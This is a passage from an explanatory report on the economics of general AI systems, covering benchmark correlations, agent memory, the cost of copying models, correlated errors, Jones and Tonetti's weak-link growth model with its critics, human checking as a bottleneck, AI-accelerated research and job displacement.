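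Researchers have begun to test models on longer stretches of work. The ORGWorld benchmark simulates nine-hour workdays in which models' responsibilities change and they have to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. If each day were independent, Fable 5.2 would complete all five days of a working week about 16% of the time. Many human employees would also fail some days by a strict standard, so it would be more useful to compare the models with people who had worked the same simulated days.

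## One general system compared with many specialised ones

AI could come to do all intellectual work through one general system or through many specialised ones that each do one job. Tests like GDPval give every task to the same model, so they measure progress towards a single system. For most of AI's history, though, only specialised systems worked, such as programs that played chess or calculated tax.

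### Nilsson, Drexler and Agüera y Arcas

Engineers have to build a special-purpose program for each job, and there are thousands of jobs. In 2005 Nilsson proposed "educable" systems instead, which people could teach a job much as they teach a new colleague. In a 2008 lecture, he quoted Alan Turing's point that one universal machine can do the work of many. An ordinary computer is already universal in Turing's sense, but somebody has to program it for each job, and Nilsson wanted to replace the programming with teaching. He had predicted in *Eye on the Prize* (1995) that general programs would use specialised ones as tools, as people do.

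The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could provide a full range of services without a single general agent. AI systems come from research and development, which is itself a set of tasks, so AI can automate it. A collection of services that can develop any missing service would then cover all work. His workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), summarise this as "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI", where CAIS stands for comprehensive AI services. If a hospital needed its leaflets in Maasai, one service could collect text, another could train a translation model and a third could test it, and none would need to be good at anything else.

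Coordination is the weak point of using many specialised services. When a company moves an employee to Berlin, somebody has to notice that a date in her lease affects her tax return, and this falls outside the job of both a translation service and a tax service. A service that understood leases, tax and everything else well enough to connect them would look a lot like Nilsson's general system, though Drexler could call it one more service. In 2026, people use a mixture of the two approaches. For example, GPT-6, a general model, wrote a specialised program to calculate tax returns, which could then run without the model.

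Agüera y Arcas thinks generality arrived with language. Developers train a language model on one narrow task, predicting the next word, but he argues that doing this requires a lot of knowledge about the world. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Musser points out that this isn't true of people, who can lose their language to brain damage and still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no clear division between language and reasoning, and that they can use other software for tasks they do badly.

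### Tasks that seemed to need everything

"AGI-complete" adapts the older term "AI-complete", which researchers use for a task that would take human-level AI to do fully. A machine that could do such a task could therefore do everything else too. "AI-complete" imitates "NP-complete", a precisely defined term in computer science. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all the others, because mathematicians know how to rewrite each of them as any other. Nobody has proved anything similar about translating a novel or describing a photograph, so calling these tasks AI-complete is an informal judgement about what they require.

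Separate programs then became good at these tasks one at a time. Microsoft's 2018 system matched human translators on isolated sentences of Chinese news, but it couldn't describe a photograph. This was possible partly because the label fits only the hardest cases. Translating Bar-Hillel's sentence "The box was in the pen" requires knowledge of toy boxes, but most sentences don't require such knowledge, and a program can learn to translate them from millions of earlier translations. Buyers also accept some mistakes, so a company can sell a program that gets 95% of sentences right long before anybody has solved the remaining 5%.

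The label may still be right about that last 5%. By 2025 a general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced the best machine translations in most language pairs. But mastering language doesn't bring every other ability with it. On Hendrycks and colleagues' inventory, GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing but none for storing long-term memories, which would be impossible if language were AGI-complete in the strict sense. The evidence fits much better with the weaker claim that language makes a very wide range of tasks possible.

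### Do AI abilities rise together?

Building one system to do every job is easier if a model that improves at one kind of work tends to improve at the rest. Zhu (2026) tested this in *One Capability or Many*, using July 2026 scores from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard. The data covered 96 model versions that had scores on all 12 benchmarks, four of which, including GDPval, imitate paid work. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared.

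The four work benchmarks didn't form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance. A simple average of the other 11 benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in scores on a work benchmark, and three factors raised this only to 81%. So models that do well on exam questions mostly do well on simulated office work too. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models, but it used scores from the same leaderboard, so it provides little independent confirmation.

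Some of this is an effect of time, because newer models are better at nearly everything. Shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among children for a similar reason, since older children have bigger feet and know more words. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%, although with so few models the size of the drop is very uncertain. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, made a similar correction for model size on an older leaderboard, and the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. A substantial common factor remained in both studies.

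Krakauer suggests that the factor is breaking up. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The second figure comes from only four models. With so few models, the first component would typically explain around 60% of the variance even if the four benchmarks were unrelated, so the 64% is almost no evidence of whether the factor weakened.

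The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes a common factor from the start. It merges 41 benchmarks into one scale, using a method from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model gets one capability number, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch AI set the scale by putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, GPT-5 would score 73% and Claude 27%. If the difficulty were 160, they would score 27% and 5%. The formula predicts a higher score for GPT-5 at any difficulty, so it cannot represent two models that are each better at different tasks.

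A single capability index is a reasonable simplification for general models, because their results on different benchmarks tend to correlate. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as coding and mathematics, and 0.79 within a category. The index works badly for specialised models. Epoch AI compares it to an IQ test and warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field.

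### How a common factor can coexist with uneven skills

The index also stops working when people are included. Most people find the puzzles in the first ARC-AGI benchmark easy and do terribly on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, therefore fits four scales instead of one. By late August 2026, the best models were above every human group, including committees of experts, on scientific knowledge. They were about level with skilled generalists on long practical tasks and below experts on abstract puzzles. These placings are rough, because only 6% of the possible scores existed and four of the ten runs ranked the human groups differently. They also predate GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3 by days.

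Some of the gaps are in skills that children learn at school. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the top model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people.

Uneven skills like these don't contradict the factor studies, because a correlation compares models with each other and not with people. A weakness that every model shares can therefore leave the common factor unchanged. Suppose three models score 60%, 80% and 96% on mathematics and 20%, 30% and 38% on reading clocks. The correlation between the two tests is 1, even though the best model still gets most of the clock questions wrong.

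The common factor also doesn't show that a single ability produces all the scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, models have a single underlying ability, and raising it makes them better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve all of them at once because customers want them all.

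Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, much weaker component of the scores, which mostly distinguished Claude models from others. Claude models were good at long computer tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, so Anthropic's investment in coding agents hadn't automatically made them excellent mathematicians. The amount developers spend on training data for particular industries may be stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to spend it if improving at one job reliably improved all the others.

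In the deep world, a model that got better at accounting would also become a better tutor without anyone training it to tutor. In the contingent world, somebody would have to pay for the tutoring data, and it might be a long time before anyone paid for data on an occupation with few workers. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since models clearly transfer some skills to tasks they never trained on.

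### Learning on the job

No training data covers all the knowledge a job requires, because much of that knowledge applies only to one workplace. A new accountant at the dentists' software firm learns over several months which supplier always bills late, which sales manager forgets to send contracts, and what the founder means by "urgent". Nobody has written these things down, and some of them will change next year.

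A language model doesn't learn such things just by working, so it needs a substitute. A developer can give it the full history each time, but this gets expensive, and the history eventually becomes too long for the model to take in. The model can also keep notes. Retraining it on new examples changes its internal settings, but takes much more effort than writing a note and can make the model worse at other things. Retraining a shared model on one firm's books could also reveal that firm's affairs to its competitors.

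AI agents that keep notes between sessions are now a standard product. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that shows which session each memory came from and lets the customer delete it or restore an earlier version, which an employer can't do with a person's bad habits. A later feature, called dreaming, reads the stored memories and up to 100 past sessions, removes duplicates and outdated entries, and writes a better-organised set, according to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* reports that the legal AI company Harvey completed about six times as many tasks with dreaming in its own tests. This is a customer's result published on the vendor's website, without the earlier completion rate.

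Independent tests from mid-2026 are less encouraging. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave agents sequences of related problems that experience should make easier. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database and earns more the fewer searches it makes. The database has quirks, such as prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. Halfway through, its owners rename the tables, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The researchers ran each system with and without its past experience and calculated

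gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scored 40% without experience and 55% with it would have a gain of 15/60, or 25%. The best system, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and kept the whole history, gained 25.4%. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2%, and ACE, a dedicated memory system that cost more to run than any other, gained 8.6%. A common failure was to form a wrong belief early and keep it despite feedback.

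Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on an obscure card-based game. The models played up to 30 times and took notes as they went, but their scores did not improve and stayed far below those of an experienced player. A strategy guide written by a person helped them modestly, and a later, more detailed guide helped more. The models were better at using good notes than at writing them, which suggests that for now a person should write the notes when handing work over to a model. Neither test included the models of late 2026, which may well do better.

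### The economics of copying

A person's experience is hard to pass on. When an accountant leaves, her replacement has to learn again which supplier is often late, whereas a thousand copies of an AI can read the same notes on the same day. Basic training also has to be repeated for each person, but not for each copy of an AI. Suppose it costs $100,000 to train a person for a profession and $2 billion to train a general AI system that can do the same work (both figures are invented).

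| Number of workers or copies | Training cost per person | Training cost per copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $100,000 | $2 billion |
| 20,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 million | $100,000 | $2,000 |

After training, each copy of a general system costs only the computing it uses. Chen and colleagues' research agents cost $4 an hour to run, or $8,000 for a 2,000-hour working year. The same computers can prepare tax returns in April and translate leases in May, while an accountant would need years to become a translator.

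A hundred specialised systems would cost less to train than the general one if each cost under $20 million. But they would cover only a hundred occupations, and $20 million is a lot to spend on a job that only 500 people do. A general system can take on such a job for little more than the cost of writing good instructions.

Specialised models win where there is a great deal of one simple task. Suppose a general model charges one cent to classify a transaction, and a small model that does nothing else charges a tenth of a cent but costs $1 million to build. The small model pays for itself after

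$1,000,000 ÷ $0.009 ≈ 111 million transactions.

The dentists' software firm handles only 12,000 transactions a year, so it should never build a specialised system. A bookkeeping company with 20,000 clients of that size would handle 240 million transactions a year and recover the cost of building one in under six months.

That calculation assumes the two models are equally accurate. If a wrong entry costs $5 to find and fix, the small model's saving of 0.9 cents per transaction disappears once it makes two more errors per thousand transactions than the general one. Accuracy therefore matters far more than computing costs here, and either kind of model can be more accurate, depending on the task. Digits found that general models had overtaken outsourced accountants at this task, while OpenAI's protein designers still relied on specialised models to choose amino-acid sequences. A firm that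 builds its own model also risks next year's general model being cheaper and better.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

Different accountants make different mistakes. If each of a thousand accountants has a 1% chance of misreading an unusual lease, about ten will get it wrong. If a thousand firms instead use copies of one system that always misreads that lease, all thousand will get it wrong. The average error rate across all their work could be the same in both cases, but insurers and regulators cope much better with ten bad sets of accounts than with a thousand on the same day. If the copies trade in the same market, their errors also move prices.

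Shared errors also weaken checking. If two reviewers each miss 5% of errors, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 0.25%. When their mistakes have a correlation of r, the share that both miss is

0.05² + r × 0.05 × 0.95

With a correlation of 0.5, that comes to 2.6%, about ten times as many. With a correlation of 1, the second reviewer is useless.

Copies of one model don't fail identically, because their answers vary between attempts. On the month-end accounting tasks, Muse Spark 1.1 sometimes succeeded on one attempt and failed on another, so comparing attempts might have corrected some failures. But it failed all eight times on 78.5% of the tasks, where more copies would probably have added little. Using another company's model as the second reviewer may help less than it seems to. The systems that Prunty and colleagues profiled came from two companies but had similar weaknesses,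 though they may not have failed on the same questions.

The advantage of uniformity is that a single correction can fix every copy, as with the faulty refund formula in GPT-5.5's tax program. But somebody has to find the error first, and the safest checks don't depend on a language model's judgement, such as comparing the ledger with the bank's record or running a proof through Lean's kernel. Translation and psychotherapy have no equivalent checks, so an employer who gave all of that work to one system would still need some people who could do it themselves.

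## Growth and discovery when most tasks are automated, and when all are

If every firm had a system that did all the intellectual work people do today, at no cost, total output would rise by less than a fifth, according to one calculation by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti. The gain would be so small because the rest of the economy, such as building sites and care homes, would limit what the free work could achieve. Research has the same problem on a smaller scale, because an AI that reads and calculates instantly may still have to wait for an experiment.

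### Weak links

Although most of the space shuttle Challenger worked perfectly, it exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had stiffened in the cold and leaked. In 1993, partly because of the accident, the economist Michael Kremer built a model of production in which one bad step can spoil the whole product. Jones calls a step that limits total output a weak link.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, describe an economy made up of weak links. Their paper is still a draft, and the numbers here come from Version 0.4, dated 29 March 2026, unless the text says otherwise. The production function, which turns amounts of each task into total output, is

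Y = Z × (α₁Y₁^r + α₂Y₂^r + …)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Y is total output, and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task that people and machines do. The α's are weights for how important the tasks are, and Z covers improvements that belong to no particular task. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is a number for how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. (Jones and Tonetti use an integral over infinitely many tasks where this version has a sum.)

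Either workers or machines can do a task, and firms use whichever is cheaper:

amount of a task = machine productivity × machines + worker productivity × workers

So a machine can fully replace a person within a task, but doing more of one task is a poor replacement for another.

Suppose the maker of hospital pumps has only two tasks, design and assembly, with weights of a half each. If σ is 0.5, then r is −1, and without Z the formula becomes

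output = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ design + 0.5 ÷ assembly)

With one unit of each task, output is 1. If AI does ten times as much design, output rises to 1.82, and even unlimited design would raise it only to 2, because somebody still has to assemble the pumps. If σ were 2, ten times as much design would raise output to 4.3, and unlimited design would make output unlimited too.

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for σ, citing a review of many studies that put the elasticity between machines and workers at about 0.3 on average, though some recent estimates run up to 0.7. Those studies count firms that hand whole tasks over to machines, so σ should be lower than their estimates. Jones and Tonetti also point to computers, whose share of US business income has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3% to 3%, even though a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily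 stand in for other tasks, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper.

### What free tasks are worth

When σ is 0.5, each task's share of the sum in the pump formula equals its share of income. Making a task free and unlimited removes its term from the sum. If the free tasks took a share s of income, 1 − s of the sum remains, and output is multiplied by

1 ÷ (1 − s)

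Software is about 2% of US GDP, so if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, unlimited free software would multiply output by about 1.02. If AI did tasks that account for a third of income, also for free and without limit, output would rise by a factor of 1.5. For other values of σ below 1, the multiplier is 1 ÷ (1 − s) raised to the power σ ÷ (1 − σ), where s is the tasks' share of income.

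| Share of income the free tasks took | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.78 | 2.68 | 10 |
| 99% | 3.16 | 7.20 | 100 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit | No limit |

When σ is 0.5, automating the first 90% of tasks adds nine times the original output, and automating the next nine percentage points adds another 90 times the original output. The last few tasks matter so much because by then only they limit output.

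Jones and Tonetti assume that intellectual work accounts for half of workers' earnings, or a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, the gain is 19%, though they give it as 18%. Jones published a related essay in the summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, which the journal's managing editor summarises in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). The gain in that summary is also 19%, but for intellectual work that makes up half of all inputs, which matches the table's figure for a σ of 0.2.

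These calculations hold the resources for the remaining tasks fixed. In practice, many of the people who used to do the automated tasks would look for other jobs. If they and their equipment moved into the remaining tasks and were as productive as those already there, those tasks would have 50% more resources. With σ at 0.5, output would then be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times its old level instead of 1.5 times. This is an upper limit, since most translators who lose their jobs can't do an electrician's work, but it shows that the calculated gains are small partly because they assume nobody changes jobs.

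Economists have also estimated AI's effect on productivity growth over the next ten years without assuming that automated work is free. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate of less than 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year. They also cite a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who changed some of his inputs and got 0.7 points.

### Seventy years of automation

Before using their model to forecast, Jones and Tonetti tested it on the past by asking how much of US productivity growth came from automation. Productivity here means total factor productivity, the part of output that economists can't explain by more workers, better-educated workers or more equipment.

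A firm gains almost nothing when it first automates a task, because it replaces a clerk with software when the two cost about the same. The gain comes later because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate the difference at 3.6 percentage points a year or more for American private business. At that rate, after 20 years the software would cost about half as much as a person doing the same work.

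They then imagined that automation had stopped in 1950. Machines could keep improving at the tasks they already did, but could not take over new ones. Private-sector productivity grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023, and at least 87% of that growth would not have happened. Mechanical threshers and adding machines would have become very cheap, but people would still have done by hand every task that had not been automated by 1950.

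The weakest part of this estimate is the count of automated tasks. No official record exists, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list at least 100 tasks for each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. It estimated that machines did 33% of private-sector tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate was half that, the smallest difference in improvement that fits the data falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the paper gives no figure for lost growth in that case.

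The 87% also depends on σ. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5. At 0.5, productivity would have fallen without new automation, because workers' skill at their tasks and all other sources of productivity would together have been declining by at least 0.9% a year, which is hard to believe. So the history fits the lower values of σ better, provided ChatGPT counted correctly.

### Two simulations

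In the simulations, automation leads to more automation. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, output rises, and the economy spends a fixed share of the extra output on research, which produces more ideas. Jones and Tonetti ran the simulations under two different assumptions about how fast machines improve.

If machines keep improving at the rate they have across private business, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than with steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes in the model then become infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person. Since no economy can have infinite income, this means only that growth becomes too fast for the model to describe.

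In both simulations, Jones and Tonetti tried three long-run possibilities. Machines eventually do everything, or 3% of tasks always need people, or the human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. For the third case they give a rough measure of how strongly automation feeds on itself:

feedback = (0.5% + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth of total output

The 0.5% is an assumed rate at which people improve at their tasks. Growth eventually settles down if the feedback is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1. With total output growing at 3%, the historical automation rate of 1.7% gives a feedback of about 1 (0.95 by the full method), and the computer industry's rate of 4% gives about 2.

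The historical result is therefore close to the borderline. If σ were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the same formula would give 1.3, and even the business-as-usual economy would eventually explode. The projected timing is more robust than the long-run outcome. On the historical assumption, the paths for all three long-run possibilities are almost identical for 75 years, so nobody could tell from GDP figures in, say, 2050 whether the last 3% of tasks would ever be automated.

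The numbers have changed a little with each new version of the simulations. Jones (2026) showed newer ones in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk at a Stanford reunion in May. The historical version had hardly changed, but in the fast one, now labelled "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reached 13% before exploding. His essay of the same name (Jones, 2026) adds that weak links may bring harm sooner even though they delay the benefits. Output rises a lot only after nearly every link is strong, but somebody who misuses AI to break into the financial system needs to damage only one link.

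### How ideas depend on earlier ideas

The loop runs through research, so the forecasts depend on how research produces ideas. Jones and Tonetti use a standard equation:

new ideas per year = q × R^λ × Q^φ

R is the amount of research, Q is the stock of existing ideas, and q is a constant. The exponent λ is 1 if twice as much research produces twice as many ideas, and lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ is positive if old ideas make new ones easier to find, and negative if people have already found the easy ones.

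Jones and Tonetti take λ = 1 and φ = −2 from earlier research. With those values, doubling the stock of ideas cuts the yield of each unit of research to a quarter. Because the stock is also twice as big, keeping it growing at the same percentage rate takes eight times as much research. This is why the number of scientists could grow for decades without economic growth speeding up.

It also limits the effect of a single burst of AI research. Suppose AI multiplied research tenfold overnight, and research then grew at its old rate. The stock of ideas would grow much faster at first, then slow down, and end up about 2.2 times (the cube root of ten) as large as it would have been otherwise. For growth to stay faster, research has to keep accelerating, which requires new ideas to produce more research.

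In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation Open Philanthropy, imagined a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", or PASTA, which would do everything people now do to advance science and technology. He argued that for most of history, more people had more ideas, which produced more food and so more people. This feedback loop broke when richer families began having fewer children. In his account, AIs that do research would restore it, since a better design or a cheaper chip allows more copies of them to run.

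PASTA would have to do every step of research, including the slow ones, though it could be several systems and could leave jobs such as hairdressing and kindergarten teaching to people indefinitely. Suppose a project takes 12 weeks of reading, analysis and writing and 40 weeks of experiment. An AI that does the first part instantly cuts the project from 52 weeks to 40, which allows 30% more projects to be done one after another in the same time. Jones similarly points out that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still decides which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

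AI could also change which ideas people look for. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, treat new ideas as combinations of old ones. In their model, AI makes it easier to combine ideas from distant fields, which favours radical research. But it also helps competitors overtake each new product sooner, so a firm has less time to profit from a risky breakthrough. Under some conditions, firms pursue more radical research as AI takes on its first research tasks, then become more cautious once it does most of them.

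Evidence suggests that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, while the range of topics studied has narrowed by nearly 5%. Productive scientists may simply adopt new tools first, so AI isn't necessarily the cause of the extra papers. The narrowing isn't universal either. After DeepMind's AlphaFold2 predicted the structures of proteins, biologists did more work on proteins whose structures were previously unknown.

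### The case for explosive growth

Jones and Tonetti's model has only one stock of ideas, and automation reaches research at the same pace as everything else. Tom Davidson, Anton Korinek and two co-authors think this leaves out what is special about AI, which may automate AI research long before plumbing. Their paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026), divides research into sectors, where progress in one can speed up progress in others.

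Their model has two loops. In the first, progress in one kind of research speeds up the others. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more software. In the second, higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and just 5% automation of other sectors produce a singularity, their word for growth without limit, within six years. Weak links don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

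Much of the argument depends on the simulation's assumption that software research is fully automated, which AI companies haven't yet achieved. But Davidson and colleagues show that growth can take off even when the rest of the economy is far from fully automated. Someone who accepts Jones and Tonetti's weak links could therefore still expect explosive growth, as long as a few research sectors are free of them.

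In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) replied to the January version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, in which output is only 4% higher by 2040. He considers the paper a good account of the past but unlikely to change the minds of people who expect rapid growth. He objects that ideas in the paper improve all tasks equally, whereas inventors would concentrate on whatever was holding the economy back, because that would pay best. He also doubts that λ and φ will stay the same once AI can search and combine everything scientists have written.

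Coey's strongest point is about incentives, but large financial rewards don't always produce quick solutions. Jones's example is self-driving cars, which were still spreading slowly more than 20 years after a 2005 race for driverless vehicles, despite the money to be made. Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third input beside people and machines. That would change less than it seems to, because machines in the model can already replace people completely at any task the machines can do. Digital workers would matter only if they could do tasks that the model reserves for people, or if firms could multiply them much faster than ordinary machines. Coey concedes that it would take a rival model to displace this one.

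A blogger who heard Jones speak disagrees with him mainly about robots. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts robots that can do general work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. If robots can do all the remaining human tasks that growth needs, it no longer matters how low σ is, because growth no longer depends on people, who improve slowly. Energy and other physical limits would constrain it instead. The blogger thinks getting from today's robots to that point will take mostly ordinary engineering. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

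### Checking as the last weak link

Even if AI could do every step of a task, someone might still have to check its work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that people's capacity to do this checking will become the binding limit on growth. The cost of having AI do a task falls with the price of computing, but the cost of checking depends on human time, which stays scarce. As AI takes on longer and more important tasks, the gap between what it can produce and what people can check widens.

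Suppose a laboratory's AI produces 1,000 results a week and its scientists can check 20. A new model that produces 10,000 would not increase the number of results anyone can rely on, because the scientists could still check only 20. Recording each step of the AI's work would let them check 40 if it halved the time each check takes.

Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to release the other 980 results unchecked, since the firms get the profit and other people bear much of the risk. They also expect people who can check the results to become scarcer. Junior accountants learn to spot errors by doing routine work for years, and if AI does that work, there may be few experienced accountants to review it later.

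The argument is a theoretical model, and it assumes people must do more of the checking than they need to. Lean's kernel checked the whole Riemann proof, which no mathematician could have done by hand. A laboratory test shows whether a protein binds without anyone reviewing the AI's reasoning. For such work, people have to check only that they set the right test. Catalini and colleagues have a stronger case where no such test exists, as with a research proposal or a course of therapy. One AI can check another's work there, but they warn that it may share the first one's blind spots.

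Other weak links could also remain even if AI became so reliable that its work needed no checking. A perfectly reliable AI scientist's drug trial would still take years, because patients take years to get better or worse.

### The pace of research in 2026

*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes two views of the use of AI in AI research. Some observers think it is the beginning of the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician I. J. Good predicted in the 1960s. Others compare it to the switch from paper to spreadsheets. Evidence from 2026 partly supports each view.

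In science generally, AI saves time without removing the slow steps. Codreanu and colleagues, from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 American and British scientists for *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026). The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Someone who finishes 40 hours of work in 33 could do about 21% more in a full 40-hour week. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

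A weak link at the testing stage would produce that result, though the scientists were estimating their own savings. A longer backlog can also help, because a biologist with 50 hypotheses can test the best five, where before she might have had only five to choose from. How much it helps depends on whether she or an AI can tell which five are best, and models were barely better than chance at a similar task in *TASTE*.

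AI research should speed up first, since many of its experiments are programs. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) says that newer models seem to make software developers materially faster, whereas the models of early 2025 slowed experienced developers down. In July, METR (2026) listed two self-reported estimates of how much more productive AI makes people: about fourfold in Anthropic's documentation for its Mythos preview and about twofold in METR's own research. Both sources advise great caution about the numbers.

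Suppose AI research needs researchers' work and computing capacity the way the pump maker needs design and assembly, with equal weights and a σ of 0.5. If researchers get four times as much done with the same computers, progress is only 1.6 times as fast.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to the news site Decrypt, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed an unusually good result from one new model to more computing capacity and organisational investment.

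But at the end of November, The News International reported on an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, whom its headline called Google DeepMind's chief. He described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the recent gains. The two statements may cover different months, or the help he called "a major factor" may have been growing steadily all along. The October statement deserves more weight because it was based on a measured index of capability.

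The best evidence of acceleration is the record of pretraining loss that OpenAI published in November. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR used this record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Based on the usual relationship between computing capacity and loss, researchers would have expected a slowdown.

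The speed-up is large, but the figures don't show that AI caused it. OpenAI's researchers may have found one or two very good ideas themselves, and a lower loss on one company's code doesn't translate directly into better work. An earlier acceleration also had a different explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures by April, and credited it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

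We can't yet tell from this evidence whether Davidson and colleagues' model or Jones and Tonetti's is more accurate. In both, the large gains come only after the weak links have gone, and an AI that writes most of a laboratory's code but needs a person for 88% of the changes still has weak links to work around. Tracking that 88% would be a clearer test. If it fell towards zero and DeepMind's progress still didn't speed up, computing capacity or something else would have to be the limit, and the six-year explosion would look much less likely.

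## Jobs and wages when one system can do every task

Machines have been taking over tasks from people for more than two centuries, yet most adults who want a job still have one, in large part because displaced workers could move to tasks that machines couldn't do. If one system could do every task, no such tasks would be left, so the past is a poor guide to what people would earn.

### Displacement and new tasks

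Suppose a bookkeeping firm spends ten hours a month on each client, and software takes over four of them. The firm now needs 40% less work per client, a drop economists call the displacement effect. Its costs also fall, and if lower prices bring in two-thirds more clients, it needs as many hours as before. The hours would also recover if each client instead started buying four hours a month of advice that nobody used to offer. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) calls the addition of such new work the reinstatement effect, and in its framework this effect always raises the demand for workers and labour's share of income.

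These effects don't have to balance. Acemoglu and Restrepo credit the fast wage growth during earlier periods of automation to other technological changes that happened at the same time. They also find that US employment grew more slowly over the three decades before their study because displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement weakened and productivity grew more slowly.

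Both ways of recovering the lost hours depend on work that software can't do. If the software could also do the other six hours of work, new clients would require more computing but no additional staff, and the software could give the advice too.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) argue that new occupations wouldn't help for long either, because new jobs mostly recombine very small tasks that people have always done. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what is wanted, writing a request, reading the result and judging whether to try again. A system that could already do each of those tasks could do the new job as soon as it appeared.

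### Comparative advantage and the price of compute

People who are worse than a machine at everything could still find paid work. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them produces everything more efficiently, provided each specialises in what it is relatively good at. The same is true of a person and an AI, as long as computing capacity is limited.

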